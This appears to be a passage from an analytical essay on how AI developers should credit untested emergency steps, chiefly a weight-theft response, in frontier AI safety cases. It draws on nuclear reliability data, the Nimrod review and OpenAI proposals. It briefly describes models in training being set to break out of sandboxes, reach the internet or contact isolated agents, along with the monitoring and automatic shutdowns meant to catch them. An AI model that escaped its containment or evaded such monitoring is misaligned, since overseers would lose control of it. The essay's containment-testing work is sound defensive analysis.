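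Analysts use human reliability analysis to try to turn such judgements into numbers. They estimate the chance that people will fail at a task from the time available, the clarity of the alarm, and people's training and stress. For example, Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) interviewed operators at a Korean nuclear plant about how long manual actions in a fire would take, and used the answers to estimate the chance of failure.

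The best-known handbook, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983, has a table for diagnosing an unusual event in a control room. The table gives a 10% chance that staff still haven't diagnosed the event after ten minutes, 1% after twenty and 0.1% after thirty. These figures come mostly from expert judgement, and the handbook gives each an uncertainty of a factor of ten in both directions, so the 1% could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 10%.

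Analysts also disagree. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy had several teams analyse the same tasks, and their results differed by more than a factor of ten, even between teams using the same method. The NRC warns in its guidance that operators can be too optimistic in interviews about how quickly they will act.

Human reliability analysis is still useful for finding the weakest part of a procedure and for comparing two designs. Its numbers are more believable for tasks that resemble those the handbook was based on, and revoking credentials after an alarm is fairly similar to working through a checklist in a control room. No comparable table of error rates exists for a chief executive deciding whether to cancel a launch, so an analyst who gives that decision an 80% chance of success is guessing.

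Someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough. In the car and aircraft industries, standards specify how thorough safety work must be for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves. A developer will probably be generous in how much credit it gives its own untested procedure.

One partial remedy is to make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues observe that a developer may be more confident in a modest claim, such as a limit on the probability of serious harm, than in a claim of no risk. For example, the claim that the response will stop at least three in ten thefts may be easy to defend, and in some safety cases it will be enough.

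### Credit on condition

The third position accepts that a step may deserve some credit before it is tested, but limits how long developers can rely on that credit and what they can do in the meantime. For example, a new American nuclear plant can start operating at low power, when an accident would do less damage, but must hold a full emergency exercise before running above 5% of full power.

OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it used smaller training runs to validate its safeguards before starting the largest, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By the start of December, OpenAI was proposing a general version, in which companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The thresholds could move as confidence in safety techniques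 grows.

OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce this. It favours setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist conceded that the values are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. A limit that depends on a developer's own measurements may not restrict that developer much.

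Conditional credit works best when the restriction reduces the risk that the untested step is meant to control. Limiting a model to a few customers reduces misuse but does little to prevent theft, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model exists. If the untested step is a response to theft, useful restrictions would include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, or postponing the next, more dangerous model.

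Temporary credit risks becoming permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft begins once every 50 years on average. The chance that one begins during a three-month grace period is about 0.5%. If the developer keeps extending the deadline until five years have passed, the chance is about 10%. The approval should therefore lapse automatically on a fixed date, so that the developer has to request and justify any extension. Even that may not be enough when the developer has spent heavily on a training run and its own employees decide whether to grant the extension.

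### Earning credit with easy tests

Once tests earn credit, developers have a reason to choose easy ones. If the only requirement is that somebody has demonstrated a step, a rehearsed exercise on a Wednesday morning earns as much credit as a surprise one at night.

Developers can also repeat a hard drill until they pass. In an earlier illustration, a team without a working step passed a hard drill 30% of the time. If attempts are independent, such a team has a 66% chance of earning credit it doesn't deserve when it tries three times and reports only its best result. A reviewer should therefore insist that the developer announce each drill to an outsider beforehand and report every attempt. The outsider should also choose the crew and the scenario.

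Limited credit can discourage testing. If expert judgement has already earned a step 80% credit, the developer may avoid testing it, since a failed exercise could reduce that credit to zero. This is a good reason to set a deadline after which the credit expires unless the developer has run the test. The developer would then lose the credit by avoiding the test as well as by failing it, so it might as well run the test and find out what is wrong.

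### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had most likely touched a hot air duct. The dangerous arrangement of fuel and hot pipes had existed for decades.

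The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had mostly prepared between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it the best chance to find the fault before the accident, but found it full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, often with little more than a note that further work was needed. The people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

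An untested emergency procedure can get through a safety case in the same way. "Exercise planned for next year" means that a hazard is still open, like those that BAE Systems left for later. But a reviewer may read it as a minor administrative matter if everyone believes that the company would obviously stop a thief.

Critics think the safety case format encourages this. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

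Defenders reply that the Nimrod's safety case was bad, and that a good one would have found the duct. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and write them with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety. Feakins and colleagues respond similarly to the weaknesses of AI safety cases, recommending lessons from industries with more experience. The search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0 also addresses part of Leveson's criticism.

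The defenders are probably right that a list of open hazards is better than no list, but they assume that someone will read it and refuse approval. The Nimrod safety case was approved even though the project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. An AI developer's safety case therefore needs a reviewer who can withhold credit, as well as a column showing which steps nobody has tested.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

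A few days after announcing its wider September pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

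IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of a run would also be responsible for responding to incidents, which would count in their performance reviews. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use versions of the model saved during training to attack their own sandboxes (the restricted environments where models run) and every service the model could reach. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

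OpenAI therefore treats containment as something to test against a determined opponent, but gives less attention to the response if containment fails. The requirements that the two outlets list assign responsibility for that response, but don't include a timed exercise to find out whether the people responsible would stop a valuable run. The vetoes help at the start of a run, when managers have time to read the safety case, but they don't show that any of those managers would answer the phone at night.

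One requirement is that the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would be easy to test, but acknowledging an alert doesn't stop anything, as OpenAI's failed shutdown on September 20 showed. A better rule would pause the run unless, within a time limit, someone decides that it can continue and gives written reasons.

The company went further in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says it now evaluates safeguards as well as models at each stage of development, and models can't advance to the next stage without a safety review. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The most urgent cases no longer depend on a human decision, because work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet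 (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought full implementation would be far ahead of current practice. That seems fair. The hypothetical safety case by Barrett and colleagues goes further because it treats the shutdown as something to test, and a real safety case should do the same for every step of the emergency response.

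### A weight-theft entry

The table shows how a hypothetical developer could report the status of its theft response in December 2026. The figures are illustrative. Credit is the assumed chance that a step succeeds.

| Step | Best evidence | Last test and its realism | Known gaps | Credit | Change that would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 18 surprise test transfers, all caught | November, live network at night | An employee who walks out with a disk | 85% | Weights moved to new machines, or new monitoring software |
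| Decide | Written policy and the opinion of three experts | Never tested | Whether a deputy would cut off customers | 80% | New chief executive or deputy, or new rules on authority |
| Act | 18 disconnections within the time limit | October, a research cluster without customers | Machines that serve customers | 95% | New data centre or cloud provider |
| Hold | 5 exercises in which staff refused to reconnect | September, in working hours with an actor | Pressure that lasts for days | 85% | A quarter of the response team replaced |
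| Recover | 18 rebuilds from backups | November, one service at a time | Rebuilding everything at once | 95% | New backup or login system |

For the four tested steps, the developer set the credit at the posterior mean from a uniform prior, which is 95% after 18 passes and 86% after five. It then cut the credit for detection by a tenth to allow for thefts that its tests don't cover, and rounded every figure down to the nearest 5%. A strict reviewer would also reduce the credit for disconnecting machines, because every test used a cluster without customers.

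If the steps are independent, the four tested ones all succeed 65% of the time. If the decision succeeds 80% of the time, the whole response succeeds 52% of the time. Suppose a theft begins once in 50 years and the developer will accept a completed theft no more than once in 100 years. The response must then stop at least half of all thefts. At 52%, the safety case just passes, with one completed theft in about 104 years.

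If the decision gets no credit, the response gets none either. The safety case must then be based on one completed theft in 50 years, twice the rate the developer will accept. The 59 successful tests and exercises of the other steps also don't count towards the claim, though they would if the decision got any credit.

Giving an untested procedure limited credit makes the result depend on a guess. If the three experts had said 75% instead of 80%, the response would succeed 49% of the time, and the safety case would narrowly fail. Nobody can judge an executive's behaviour that precisely, so the reviewer shouldn't let an opinion about it decide whether the case passes.

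Passing three realistic exercises in a row would justify the experts' guess of 80% for the decision, using the same calculation as for the other steps. The reviewer could therefore give the developer three months to hold the exercises, with an outsider choosing the scenarios. To stay within its target during those months without relying on the response, the developer would have to halve the chance of theft, perhaps by removing most copies of the weights from its network. It should wait if it can't show that it has reduced the chance by that much.

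The developer could also stop relying on the decision for clear cases. The NRC's guidance advises plants that fail a demonstration to change the action or install physical protection instead. An automatic cut-off that worked in 80% of thefts would take the decision's place in the calculation.

### When test evidence expires

The last column of the table matters because a test result describes the company as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models it has released and some that it uses internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI will also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if a new connection to other software increases the risk.

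Those are sensible reasons to review a model, but a theft response can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If 15% of managers leave each year, independently of one another, there is only a 44% chance that all five people with emergency authority will still be there after a year (illustrative figures). Nuclear plants repeat their demonstrations of complex actions partly to check that the route to the equipment is still clear.

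A new model can also invalidate evidence about the old response. If engineers compress the next model from 2,000 gigabytes to 1,000, a thief can copy it in half the time. Staff who respond as fast as before could then be too late, so the developer needs to recalculate the time margin before it trains or stores the new model.

Under strict expiry rules, a company might postpone a security upgrade to avoid losing credit for its old tests. The reviewer can reduce this problem by voiding credit only for the steps that the upgrade affects and allowing a short period for retesting them. New backup software, for instance, is a reason to repeat the rebuild, but not the test of phoning executives at night.
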